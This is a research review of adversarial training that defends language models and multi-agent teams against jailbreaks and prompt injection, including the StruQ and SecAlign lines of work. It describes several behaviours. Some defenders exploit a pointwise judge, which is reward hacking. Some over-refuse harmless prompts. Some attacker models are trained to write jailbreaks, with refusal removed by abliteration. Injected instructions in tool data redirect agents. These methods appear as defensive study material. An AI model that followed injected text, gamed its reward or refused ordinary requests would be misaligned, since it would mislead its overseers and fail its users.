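|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 26.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 29.9 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
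| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |

The safety gains are large for both models, and knowledge scores barely moved. The change in helpfulness depends on the measure. Llama's Arena-Hard score rose by 7.4 points, which is more than noise would usually produce on 500 prompts. But the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that it answered fell from nearly all to about seven in ten. Users would probably find the trained model somewhat better for ordinary questions, but it would often fail to help with harmless questions worded like a jailbreak. XSTest suggests a slight improvement because its prompts contain alarming words but lack the elaborate structure of a jailbreak.

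Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's over-refusal to a weak attacker. They think Qwen is better at writing harmless prompts that look like attacks, so its defender gets more practice with them. In the Llama experiments, the attacker was an "abliterated" Llama, a version with its tendency to refuse removed, because the ordinary version would not write attacks. To support their explanation, they note that Self-RedTeam shows the same gap, with Qwen answering 98.4% of the harmless prompts and Llama 72.8%. But Paulus and colleagues trained that Llama model themselves, and Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for theirs.

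The training algorithm, along with the attacker and the data, affects how much usefulness a model loses. When a version of AdvGame trained Llama using reinforcement learning with numerical scores, only 1.7% of HarmBench attacks succeeded. But that model answered just 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and its Arena-Hard score fell to 20.7. A third version, with a different preference loss, answered 78.8% of the harmless prompts and scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard.

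Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also used numerical scores, but report that general utility was preserved. They trained the attacker alone before co-training. They scored answers to harmless prompts for relevance and detail, and gave no credit for merely not refusing. They also found that the attacker's methods became less varied over time, which may limit how well the defender handles new attacks.

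### Two different results for Self-RedTeam on Llama

Paulus and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam as a baseline, and for Llama they found far more damage than Liu and colleagues had reported.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues, before → after | Paulus and colleagues, before → after | Abliterated Llama, untrained (Paulus and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 → 21.4 | 29.9 → 13.1 | 27.2 |
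| MMLU | 68.0 → 67.6 | 69.3 → 64.8 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.7 → 51.6 | 83.2 → 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 98.4% → 93.6% | 98.8% → 72.8% | 99.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 92.4% → 94.9% | 84.4% → 75.6% | 84.8% |

The two teams probably found such different changes because they tested different models, as their different test settings can't explain the gap. For Qwen, Paulus and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' released models and found only a small drop on AlpacaEval, from 29.9 to 28.6. For Llama, they trained their own model with the public code.

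This training may have started from the abliterated Llama, because the trained model's MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores are close to that version's. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the Self-RedTeam model scored 60.9, which is also close to the abliterated Llama's 59.8 and well below the original's 71.7. If it did start from the abliterated version, most of the apparent loss of knowledge and reasoning came from the choice of starting model rather than from self-play.

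Missing utility data might explain the fall on AlpacaEval, but the starting model would not, since the abliterated Llama scored 27.2. When Liu and colleagues trained an abliterated Llama, its score fell from 19.2 to 10.5 without utility data and to 16.3 with them. The larger drop is similar in proportion to the one that Paulus and colleagues found. The safety results fit this explanation less well, because WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time against Liu and colleagues' abliterated model trained without utility data, but only 11.5% of the time against the model that Paulus and colleagues trained. The teams used different judges, so this comparison is rough, and the published figures are not enough to determine what caused the fall.

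Wen and colleagues copied their Llama figures for Self-RedTeam from the original paper, so those figures can't be used to decide between the two. For now, the evidence that Self-RedTeam preserves ordinary performance is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

### Which parts of the training matter

Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed |
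|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.4 | 55.5 | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| full AdvGame | 30.7 | 61.3 | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| fixed attacker | 29.9 | 61.8 | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| pointwise judge | 29.2 | 56.3 | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| no model averaging | 27.3 | 60.6 | 19.9% | 49.5% |

The fixed attacker had learned to write prompts in the right format but not to make them more effective. Training the defender against it, rather than against an attacker that keeps learning, nearly doubled the success of WildJailbreak attacks but left the Arena-Hard score unchanged. The defender therefore improved on the original model's Arena-Hard score with either attacker.

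The judge seems to matter more for helpfulness. With a pointwise judge, which scores each response separately and picks the higher score as the winner, the Arena-Hard gain almost disappeared and safety got worse. But the rewards recorded during training looked better than with the pairwise judge, so the defender had probably learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. These results suggest that the gain in answer quality came mainly from a good reward for helpfulness. The clearest test would be a run with that reward and no attacks, which Paulus and colleagues did not report.

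In model averaging, a running average of the model's recent versions, rather than the latest version alone, generates the responses used in training. Removing it hurt safety the most, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 49.5% of the time. The Arena-Hard score hardly changed, and the IFBench score fell by about three points. Paulus and colleagues think averaging keeps the models from adjusting too much to recent updates.

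Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same Qwen model and got a different result. They also trained separate models, but they first gave the attacker supervised training on jailbreaks, and they used no utility data.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7 |
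| no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5 |
| fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5 |
| co-trained attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2 |
| co-trained attacker, defender must write reasoning | 13.6% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 30.8 |

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training the attacker alongside the defender preserved ordinary performance, but a fixed attacker led to slightly better safety on WildJailbreak. In AdvGame, co-training improved safety and made no difference to helpfulness. Differences between the fixed attackers may explain these results. The one used by Wen and colleagues was already skilled, so the defender could learn to refuse anything written in its style, even harmless requests. AdvGame's fixed attacker had learned only the format and probably challenged the defender less.

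In the run without an attacker, the defender answered almost every safe XSTest prompt but only half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. It had trained on plain harmful requests, so it may have learned to treat an elaborate prompt as a sign of danger. Training without an attacker doesn't always have this effect. Liu and colleagues trained a defender-only version of the same Qwen model, rewarding it for answering harmless requests, and it answered 98.5% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

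The last row of the table supports the earlier finding about hidden reasoning, since requiring it lowered both compliance and the AlpacaEval score. Wen and colleagues dropped this requirement for the defender, but their claim that the method does not compromise helpfulness is still better supported for some models than for others. Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval score barely changed (24.2 before and 24.1 after), but Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 38.1 to 31.0, and the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

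Two other projects support the claim that co-training improves safety but provide less evidence about whether it reduces task accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) trained one attacker against several defenders at once and found that self-play made defenders more robust on held-out tests. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) reports that its co-trained defender kept more utility than two defences that don't retrain the model, though the undefended model was slightly better on some measures.

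## Reported accuracy gains in multi-agent systems

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame each train a single defender. Many applications instead use a team of agents that message each other, so one misled agent can mislead the others. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such teams against attackers that learned at the same time. They report lower attack success and task accuracy up to 3.67% higher than before training. The abstract of a 2026 version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same figures.

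The experiment can't show that safety training against attacks made the agents better at ordinary work, because they also earned rewards for solving mathematics problems. The gain is also small compared with the noise in tests of this size.

### How AdvEvo-MARL trains a team

Pan and colleagues connected each team's three agents in one of three ways. In a chain, each agent sees only the message from the agent before it. In a tree, two agents exchange messages and a third summarises them and writes the final answer. In the complete layout, every agent can message every other. The agents are Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and they do not share parameters.

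An untrained attacker would write weak attacks, and the defenders would learn little from them. Pan and colleagues therefore first trained the attackers with supervised fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. They built these from 1,000 harmful requests in public datasets, adding versions reworded as jailbreaks and the reasoning that leads from the original requests to the reworded ones.

Reinforcement learning then updated the attackers and defenders together. The defenders' ordinary tasks were 4,000 mathematics problems. The paper names MATH-500 as their source, but that set has only 500 problems, so they probably came from the larger MATH collection. The rewards are

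$$R_{\text{defender}} = \alpha s + \beta t + \gamma f, \qquad R_{\text{attacker}} = \gamma f - \alpha s .$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a safe output and −1 for an unsafe one, and $t$ is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. The format term $f$ is 0.5 if the response has the required structure and −0.1 if it doesn't. A defender's reward depends on both its own response and the team's final output. Otherwise an agent that behaved unsafely could receive the full reward if its teammates corrected the result.

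The safety weight $\alpha$ is 1 and the task weight $\beta$ is 0.5 for the first half of training, and the two then swap. Leaving out the format term, a defender's reward is:

| Response | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| safe and correct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| safe but wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| unsafe but correct | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| unsafe and wrong | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A defender that refused every mathematics problem would earn 0.5 per problem in the first half and lose 0.5 per problem in the second. The second half therefore gives the agents a strong incentive to solve problems, and it scores an unsafe response with the right answer above a safe refusal.

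The group baseline decides which responses become more likely. Training compares each agent's reward with the average for its group $G$, which is either the attackers or the defenders:

$$\hat A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G} R_j .$$

Suppose two defenders each earn 1.5 and the third earns −0.5. The average is 0.83, so the first two each have an advantage of 0.67 and the third has −1.33. The update makes the first two responses more likely and the third less likely. As written, the formula cancels any reward that all the defenders share, so if all three solve a problem safely, each advantage is zero and they learn nothing from it. The actual code may compute the average differently.

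### How far unsafe behaviour spread

Pan and colleagues attacked the teams through one agent's profile, the messages between agents and the user's instructions. They measured the attack success rate and the contagion rate, which is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point, even if the final output is harmless. They compared the trained teams with untrained teams and with teams that had an extra guard agent monitoring all messages. The table gives averages for the 7B model over the seven combinations of attack and test questions.

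| Layout | Attack success, untrained | Attack success, with guard | Attack success, trained | Contagion, untrained | Contagion, with guard | Contagion, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 18.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 23.1% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Tree | 28.4% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 25.8% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| Complete | 30.8% | 8.6% | 6.3% | 50.3% | 33.0% | 27.0% |

Training reduced attack success more than the guard did in every layout, and it does not require running another model. The guard still provided most of the benefit that training did.

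Pan and colleagues describe contagion more favourably in their text than their table supports. They write that their models "strive to retain CR [contagion rate] below 35%" in all settings, but six of the table's 42 values for the trained teams are above 35%. Three of those are above 45% (50.42% and 47.22% for the 3B model and 45.22% for the 7B model), all from the complete layout with AIME questions. They also write that attack success against the other systems reached 65.53% in this layout, but the table lists that number as a contagion rate. The highest attack success rate there is 42.57%.

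Contagion can be high even when attacks rarely succeed. In the 7B case with 45.22% contagion, only 3.33% of attacks produced a harmful final output. The final output may matter most for a team of agents that only answers questions. But if the agents could send emails or run code, an unsafe agent might do damage before the team finished its work.

### Accuracy by model size

Pan and colleagues tested ordinary performance on AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems from programming websites. The trained 7B team scored higher than the untrained one on all three, but the 3B team lost up to 3%, so training did not consistently improve accuracy. The 3.67% gain is the best result from at least six comparisons.

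The researchers emphasise that the 7B team improved at science and coding although its ordinary training tasks were all in maths. They take this as evidence that safety training need not reduce ability. The results support that conclusion for the 7B model, since none of its scores fell.

### What the comparisons show about the attacker

Training changed several things at once. The agents practised mathematics with a reward for correct answers, learned to work from each other's messages and got used to the required format. Any of these could raise scores without an attacker. Pan and colleagues also tested three variants, each of which changed one part of the method:

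| Variant | Reported advantage of the full method | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| fixed attacks | up to 4% in task scores; 12% in safety under the profile attack | whether a learning attacker is better than a fixed one |
| agents trained singly | up to 4% in task scores; 12% in safety under the profile attack | whether agents benefit from training together |
| no group baseline | better accuracy and safety, with more stable training | whether this way of computing updates helps |

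None of these variants removed the attacks while keeping the mathematics reward. Without that control, even a clear advantage over fixed attacks would not show that attacks help.

A method can beat both an untrained team and a variant trained on fixed attacks even if its own adversarial training lowers accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained team scores 30% and training on mathematics alone raises this to 36%. Adding fixed attacks to the training lowers the score to 30%, while adding a learning attacker instead lowers it to 34%. The full method, which uses the learning attacker, then scores 4 points higher than the other two but 2 points lower than training on mathematics alone.

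Pan and colleagues suggest that learning attackers help defenders develop more general problem-solving skills. They found that the attackers' prompts became more varied later in training, which could keep the defenders from overfitting to a few kinds of attack. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between fixed and learning attackers. It also fits the result from Wen and colleagues, whose single defender gave worse answers after training against a fixed attacker than after training against one that kept learning.

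*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) gives further support from a single agent. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, accuracy was 30.89% after training against a fixed attacker and 36.70% when the attacker learned too. The fixed attacker also wrote new tasks during training, so fresh examples alone don't explain the gain. But this comparison also lacks a baseline trained without attacks. In both papers, a learning attacker may just do less harm to ordinary performance than a fixed one.

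Training agents together can improve their accuracy even without an attacker. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two agents on a path-planning task and rewarded them only for doing the task well. The agents solved 96% of the problems when they trained as a team, compared with 16% when they trained separately and then worked together. Agents that train together can learn to use each other's output, which could also have helped the teams in AdvEvo-MARL.

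The method of computing training updates can greatly affect accuracy. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues trained a team of Qwen3-8B agents with GRPO, which compares each response with the average for its group. The team's score on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, fell from 17.6% to 10.3%. With a version that compared only responses from the same agent at the same point in the conversation, the score instead rose to 18.1%. Neither case involved attacks.

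In AdvEvo-MARL, removing the group baseline made the defenders' responses about 13% shorter over the last 50 training steps. Pan and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution, but unstable training could also have shortened the responses.

### What task rewards achieve without attacks

Other experiments suggest what the missing control might have shown. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained three kinds of team on mathematics or coding, using Qwen3 models of three sizes and rewarding only correct final answers. All 36 combinations of team, task, model size and parameter sharing scored higher after training than before. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a single model on mathematics alone and found gains in science and coding as well.

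| Study | Model | Training reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | team of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents | coding | LiveCodeBench | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues | voting team of Qwen3-1.7B agents | mathematics | held-out mathematics | 31.2 | 50.9 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | mathematics | GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 |
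| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 |

The result from Zhao and colleagues is the closest match in model and setting. Their agents are of the same model family and size as the larger team in AdvEvo-MARL, and they gained 4.9 points without any attacks, but they were trained on coding problems rather than mathematics.

Huan and colleagues show that gains in mathematics can carry over to other subjects, but they started from a base model, which had much more to gain than a finished chat model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, also found broader gains after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

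The mathematics reward in AdvEvo-MARL is a likely cause of the reported gain, but these studies can't show how much of the gain it explains. Task rewards don't always improve accuracy. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a single Qwen3-1.7B agent's score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.4% to 10.0% after training on mathematics.

A direct test would train three teams from the same starting models. One would practise mathematics without attacks, another would face attacks without a mathematics reward, and the third would do both. The first and third teams should see the same number of mathematics problems, so that time spent on attacks doesn't reduce the third team's practice. *Peer Pressure* (2026) uses a similarly controlled design for attackers and defenders in code security. Its variants start from the same model and train on the same scenarios for the same number of steps, and the researchers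 compare them on the same test items.

### Whether the tests could detect a gain of 3.67 points

The benchmarks are small. AIME 2024 and 2025 contain 60 questions between them. The paper says that GPQA Diamond has 100 questions, but the full set has 198. Many of the paper's attack rates on this benchmark also fit 198, such as 0.51% and 1.52%, which are one and three cases. The rates for LiveCodeBench imply about 175 problems. Standard errors for one answer per question would be:

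| Benchmark | Questions | Extra correct answers for a 3.67-point gain | Standard error at 10% accuracy | At 20% accuracy | At 33% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 2.2 | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 6.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7.3 | 2.1 points | 2.8 points | 3.3 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 6.4 | 2.3 points | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |

If a team scores about 33% on GPQA Diamond before and after training, and the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% interval for the change is about ±9 points. A change of 3.67 points and the smaller model's 3% loss are both well within that range.

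To see how large a test would need to be, suppose training really raises accuracy from $p_1 = 0.33$ to $p_2 = 0.3667$. The number of independent questions needed for each team, with an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Each team needs to answer $(7.84 \times 0.453) / 0.00135 \approx 2{,}600$ questions. With 198 questions, the chance of detecting a true gain of this size is about 12%.

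A paired comparison needs fewer questions, about 1,300 if the correlation between the two teams' results is 0.5. That is still three times the 433 in the three benchmarks combined. Averaging repeated answers to each question would reduce the number further.

Pan and colleagues don't give error bars or the number of training runs, or say whether they averaged scores over repeated answers. They seem to have done some averaging, since a gain of 3.67% doesn't match a whole number of questions out of 60, 198 or 175. For example, five attempts at each AIME question would give 300 answers, and 11 more correct answers out of 300 is 3.67%. The figure might instead be a relative increase, in which case a score of 33% would have risen by only about 1.2 points.

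Choosing the largest of several gains can also overstate the effect of training. Even if training had no effect on any benchmark for either model size, with one answer per question the largest of the six changes would average about 6 points if the answers before and after training were independent, or about 4 points if their correlation were 0.5. The 7B team's improvement on all three benchmarks is slightly better evidence, but it would happen by chance one time in eight.

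Scores on larger tests still vary somewhat because of noise from training. Zeng and colleagues evaluated their mathematics teams on 1,412 problems and treated differences of less than about 2 points as ties, because scores varied by that much between nearby stages of the same training run. A second training run of AdvEvo-MARL could therefore show whether its gain is repeatable, but testing the same trained model on more questions could not.

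### The earlier Evo-MARL experiment

The same research group had already reported gains in both safety and accuracy in *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The method trained a chain of three defender agents to analyse a problem, solve it and check the answer. The agents shared one set of parameters and earned 1 point for a safe final response and another 0.5 for a correct one, with penalties for unsafe or wrong responses.

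Evo-MARL used a search procedure that altered and combined attack prompts, then kept those that worked best against the current team. The attacks could therefore adapt to the defenders, as in AdvEvo-MARL, but Evo-MARL did not train an attacker model.

The attack success rate fell on all three safety tests for both model sizes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) agents, for example, it fell from 69% to 48% on HarmBench's image-and-text prompts. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 43% to 48% for the 1.5B agents and from 57% to 60% for the 3B agents. Scores on a creative-writing test, which counts how many trivia answers a story includes, rose from 8.2% to 8.6% for the 1.5B agents and from 13.8% to 15.2% for the 3B agents.

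The accuracy results have the same weaknesses as the later ones. The mathematics test used only 100 problems, so the 95% interval for the five-point gain is about ±14 points if the answers are independent. The training rewarded correct answers, and Pan and colleagues didn't include a version trained without attacks. They concluded that the method improves both safety and task performance. The evidence is much stronger for safety than for task performance, although the paper doesn't show how much of the safety improvement depends on the attacks adapting.

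### Defences added without training

Defences that leave a model's parameters unchanged can also make a team of agents less useful. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a malicious message, which could spread through the team and lead to the laboratory being damaged. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each of five OpenAI models under each defence.

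Two of the defences used prompt instructions to make agents wary of suspicious messages or have them act against the messages. The other two gave agents a false memory of handling a malicious message safely, either by only refusing it or by also warning other agents. Peigné and colleagues called these memories vaccines. In a separate experiment, they tested whether agents would still follow unusual but harmless instructions.

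| Defence | Simulations without damage | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| instruction to act against attacks | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made agents much less cooperative. When its prompt told it to act against attacks, one version of GPT-4o prevented damage in every simulation, up from 80.6%, but the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. The memories had almost no effect on cooperation on average, although the paper's abstract says that the defences tended to reduce collaboration.

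A possible reason is that a general warning makes every unusual message look suspicious, whereas a memory gives the agent a specific example of a malicious one. The memories came from scenarios that differed from the test attack, so the agents weren't just recognising that attack. The memory of refusing didn't help GPT-4o mini, which avoided damage in half of the simulations both with that memory and with no defence.

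These results measure whether agents follow harmless instructions, not how accurately they solve difficult problems. AdvEvo-MARL measured accuracy on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench but did not test for over-refusal. Its training could have made agents reject unusual but harmless requests from other agents, as the safety instructions did here, without lowering those scores.

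## Experiments that train tool-using agents to ignore injected instructions

A general warning in the prompt made the agents in the simulated laboratory reject harmless instructions as well as malicious ones. Training can teach a narrower rule, which is to follow the user's instructions and treat everything in retrieved material as data, even when it is worded as an order. A model has to keep track of where each piece of text came from to apply this rule, but it doesn't have to judge whether an instruction is harmful.

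### Separate slots for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-part defence. The first part is an ordinary program that puts the trusted instruction and the outside text into separate slots, marked by separators used for nothing else. The program deletes any copies of the separators from the outside text, so an attacker can't use them to fake the start of a new instruction.

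The second part is a model fine-tuned to respect the slots. Chen and colleagues started with 7-billion-parameter base models and a standard set of instructions with answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they inserted an unrelated instruction into any outside text and kept the answer to the original instruction as the target.

The separators were new to the models, and fine-tuning was too short to teach their meaning from scratch. Each separator therefore started with the embedding of the ordinary word it replaced, which made the answers much better.

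The training had little effect on the AlpacaEval win rate, which went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The undefended models had the same fine-tuning without the inserted instructions, so the comparison is fair. Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against the undefended models and at most 2% of the time against the trained ones. The strongest computed attack still succeeded against the trained models in more than half of cases.

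### How SecAlign builds preferred and rejected answers

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), the successor to StruQ, traces StruQ's weakness to its training loss, $-\log p_\theta(y_w|x)$, where $x$ is the attacked input and $y_w$ the answer to the user's instruction. Minimizing this loss makes the right answer more likely, but a language model can produce so many different answers that this may hardly lower the probability of the one the attacker wants.

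SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, which a script can assemble without any human labelling:

1. It takes an example with an instruction, some data and an answer. In the paper's illustration, the instruction asks for a Python function and the data describe the task, which is to determine whether a number is prime.
2. It picks a second example at random, such as the question "Do dinosaurs exist?", and adds it to the end of the first example's data.
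3. The first example's answer, the Python function, becomes the preferred answer $y_w$. The second example's answer, that dinosaurs are extinct, becomes the rejected answer.

Preference optimisation then uses the same loss as the defender in AdvGame. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. The loss then falls from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.13 only when the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one reach $e^{20}$ times their original value, so training pushes the probabilities of the two answers far apart. In one experiment with Llama 7B, the average log-probability of the rejected answer fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

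The strongest computed attack on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. StruQ lowered the model's win rate by about 4.5 points, while SecAlign did not lower it.

Both papers measured utility only on single answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Just 208 of these come with outside text, the part of the input that the training targeted, so the test could easily miss damage to the way a model handles data. Neither paper tested whether the trained model could still work as an agent.

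### The collapse on agent tasks

In *Meta SecAlign*, the next project, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much more capable model, and ran such tests. Without attacks, the undefended model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, while the model trained with the original SecAlign recipe completed 6.2%, or six tasks.

Scores on other tests barely reflected this. Accuracy fell by only half a point on MMLU and 2.3 points on MMLU-Pro, and the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 5.5 points. The win rate fell more on SEP, a set of 9,160 instructions that all come with data, from 62.1% to 51.6%.

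Chen and colleagues think the model had learned a shortcut. Every SecAlign training example had an inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model could get every example right by ignoring whatever came last, without learning to tell the user's slot from the data slot.

The researchers illustrate the failure with a user who asks an agent to update next month's rent. The agent first looks up the existing payment. In the main AgentDojo tests, the researchers repeated the user's request after each tool result, a common precaution that reminds the agent of its task. This puts the genuine request in the same position as the injections in training, so a model that has learned to ignore the last instruction ignores the request and doesn't update the rent.

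The reminder probably worsened the collapse on AgentDojo, but it can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell on the SEP and AlpacaEval tests, which did not use it.

### Varied positions and self-generated labels

Meta SecAlign changes the training data in two ways. It places the injected instruction before the data in half of the examples and after it in the other half, so the model can't succeed just by ignoring the last instruction. Chen and colleagues also replaced the original answers, which came from the much older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, with answers generated by the undefended Llama model itself. The preferred answer is its response to the original instruction without the injection, and the rejected answer is its response to the injected instruction.

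With self-generated labels, and with $p_0$ standing for the model before defence training, the goal is roughly

$$p_\theta(y\,|\,\text{instruction},\ \text{data}+\text{injection}) \approx p_0(y\,|\,\text{instruction},\ \text{data}).$$

The model should respond to a prompt under attack the same way it already did without the attack. This doesn't require it to change its style or how it solves problems. But training on answers from text-davinci-003 also teaches the model to write like text-davinci-003 whenever the data slot isn't empty.

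The table shows the effect of each change on the 70B model. WASP is a test of web navigation with 37 user tasks.

| Position of the injection in training | Source of the preferred answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | GPQA Diamond | WASP tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence training | none | 59.8% | 14.7% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| always at the end | older model | 6.2% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 45.9% |
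| start or end | older model | 15.5% | 0.0% | 50.5% | 48.6% |
| always at the end | the model itself | 15.5% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 48.6% |
| start or end | the model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% | 48.0% | 59.5% |

Either change alone raised the number of completed AgentDojo tasks from six to only 15, while both together raised it to 82. The model trained on its own answers still lost accuracy when the injection was always at the end. It had the lowest GPQA score, and its score on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, fell from 91.3% to 76.6%. The IFEval drop is consistent with the shortcut, since IFEval prompts often end with the requirement that the program checks.

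Chen and colleagues also tried preferred answers from GPT-5, and the trained model then completed 57.7% of AgentDojo tasks. This recovered most of the utility lost with answers from text-davinci-003, so much of that loss came from the poor quality of those answers. But the result was still 27 points below that from Llama 3.3's own answers, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model. The 95% interval for that difference, measured on 97 tasks, is about 12 points either way. Similarity to the model's own answers seems to matter in addition to quality, as it did when s1.1-7B restated its safety examples in its own words.

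The attack success rate is lower in the middle three rows (0%) than for the final model (1.9%) partly because a model that completes so few ordinary tasks would probably fail at most of the attacker's tasks too. On SEP, where a model only has to write a reply, attacks succeeded 12.4% of the time against the original SecAlign model and 4.0% against the improved one. An earlier version of the paper used weaker attacks and found the opposite order, with 1.1% for the original model and 4.8% for the improved one, so it isn't certain which is more secure. None of these tests used attacks optimised against the trained model, and Chen and colleagues expect optimised attacks to succeed considerably more often.

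A larger training set did not help either. When Chen and colleagues used the original recipe on 50,000 examples from another collection, the model completed only 5.2% of AgentDojo tasks, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 67.7% to 49.7%. Attacks on SEP still succeeded 66.8% of the time. The team suspects that the longer texts in this collection made the injections less prominent and so too easy to ignore. Like LIMO32B after SafeChain training, this model lost ability without gaining much security.

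### Why the trained model completed more tasks

With no attacker present, the improved model completed 24 more AgentDojo tasks than the undefended one, a gain of 24.7 points. The 95% interval is about 12 points either way, so noise from the small number of tasks can't explain the gain. A task reward can't explain it either, because the training data were general instructions and contained no tool use.

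The reminder explains part of the gain. Without it, the undefended model completed 62.9% of tasks and the trained model 79.4%, a difference of 16.5 points. The reminder slightly hurt the undefended model and helped the trained one. The same pattern appears in a public database of individual results on AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, where repeating the user's request lowered the undefended Llama's average score from 0.307 to 0.266 and raised the trained model's from 0.406 to 0.420. These averages mix attacked and unattacked cases, so they can't confirm the size of the gain when there is no attack.

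A further experiment ties the gain to the training itself. Chen and colleagues had trained only a small set of added parameters, which change each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA .$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are the trained matrices, $r$ is their rank and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Lowering $\alpha$ after training weakens the defence, and setting $\alpha=0$ restores the original model. The results below come from the paper's first version, in which the gain on AgentDojo was slightly smaller.

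| $\alpha$ | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | GPQA Diamond | WASP tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% | 14.1% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 16.0% | 48.0% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 10.6% | 49.0% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 3.5% | 47.0% | 54.1% |
| 8 | 77.3% | 2.0% | 48.0% | 59.5% |

Utility on AgentDojo rose steadily up to half strength and then levelled off. At $\alpha=1$ the model already completed seven more tasks, though it was no harder to attack. This suggests that the fine-tuning changed how the model handles tool results in general, and that the change helped with or without an attacker.

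Chen and colleagues inspected the agents' logs but could not determine what that change was. A possible explanation comes from another of their tests, in which they put 804 sentences worded as orders into the data slot and asked the model to rewrite each one more concisely. The undefended Llama did this correctly 19.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the trained model. The undefended model evidently confuses data with instructions even when nobody is attacking it, and an agent with this fault could easily lose track of its task.

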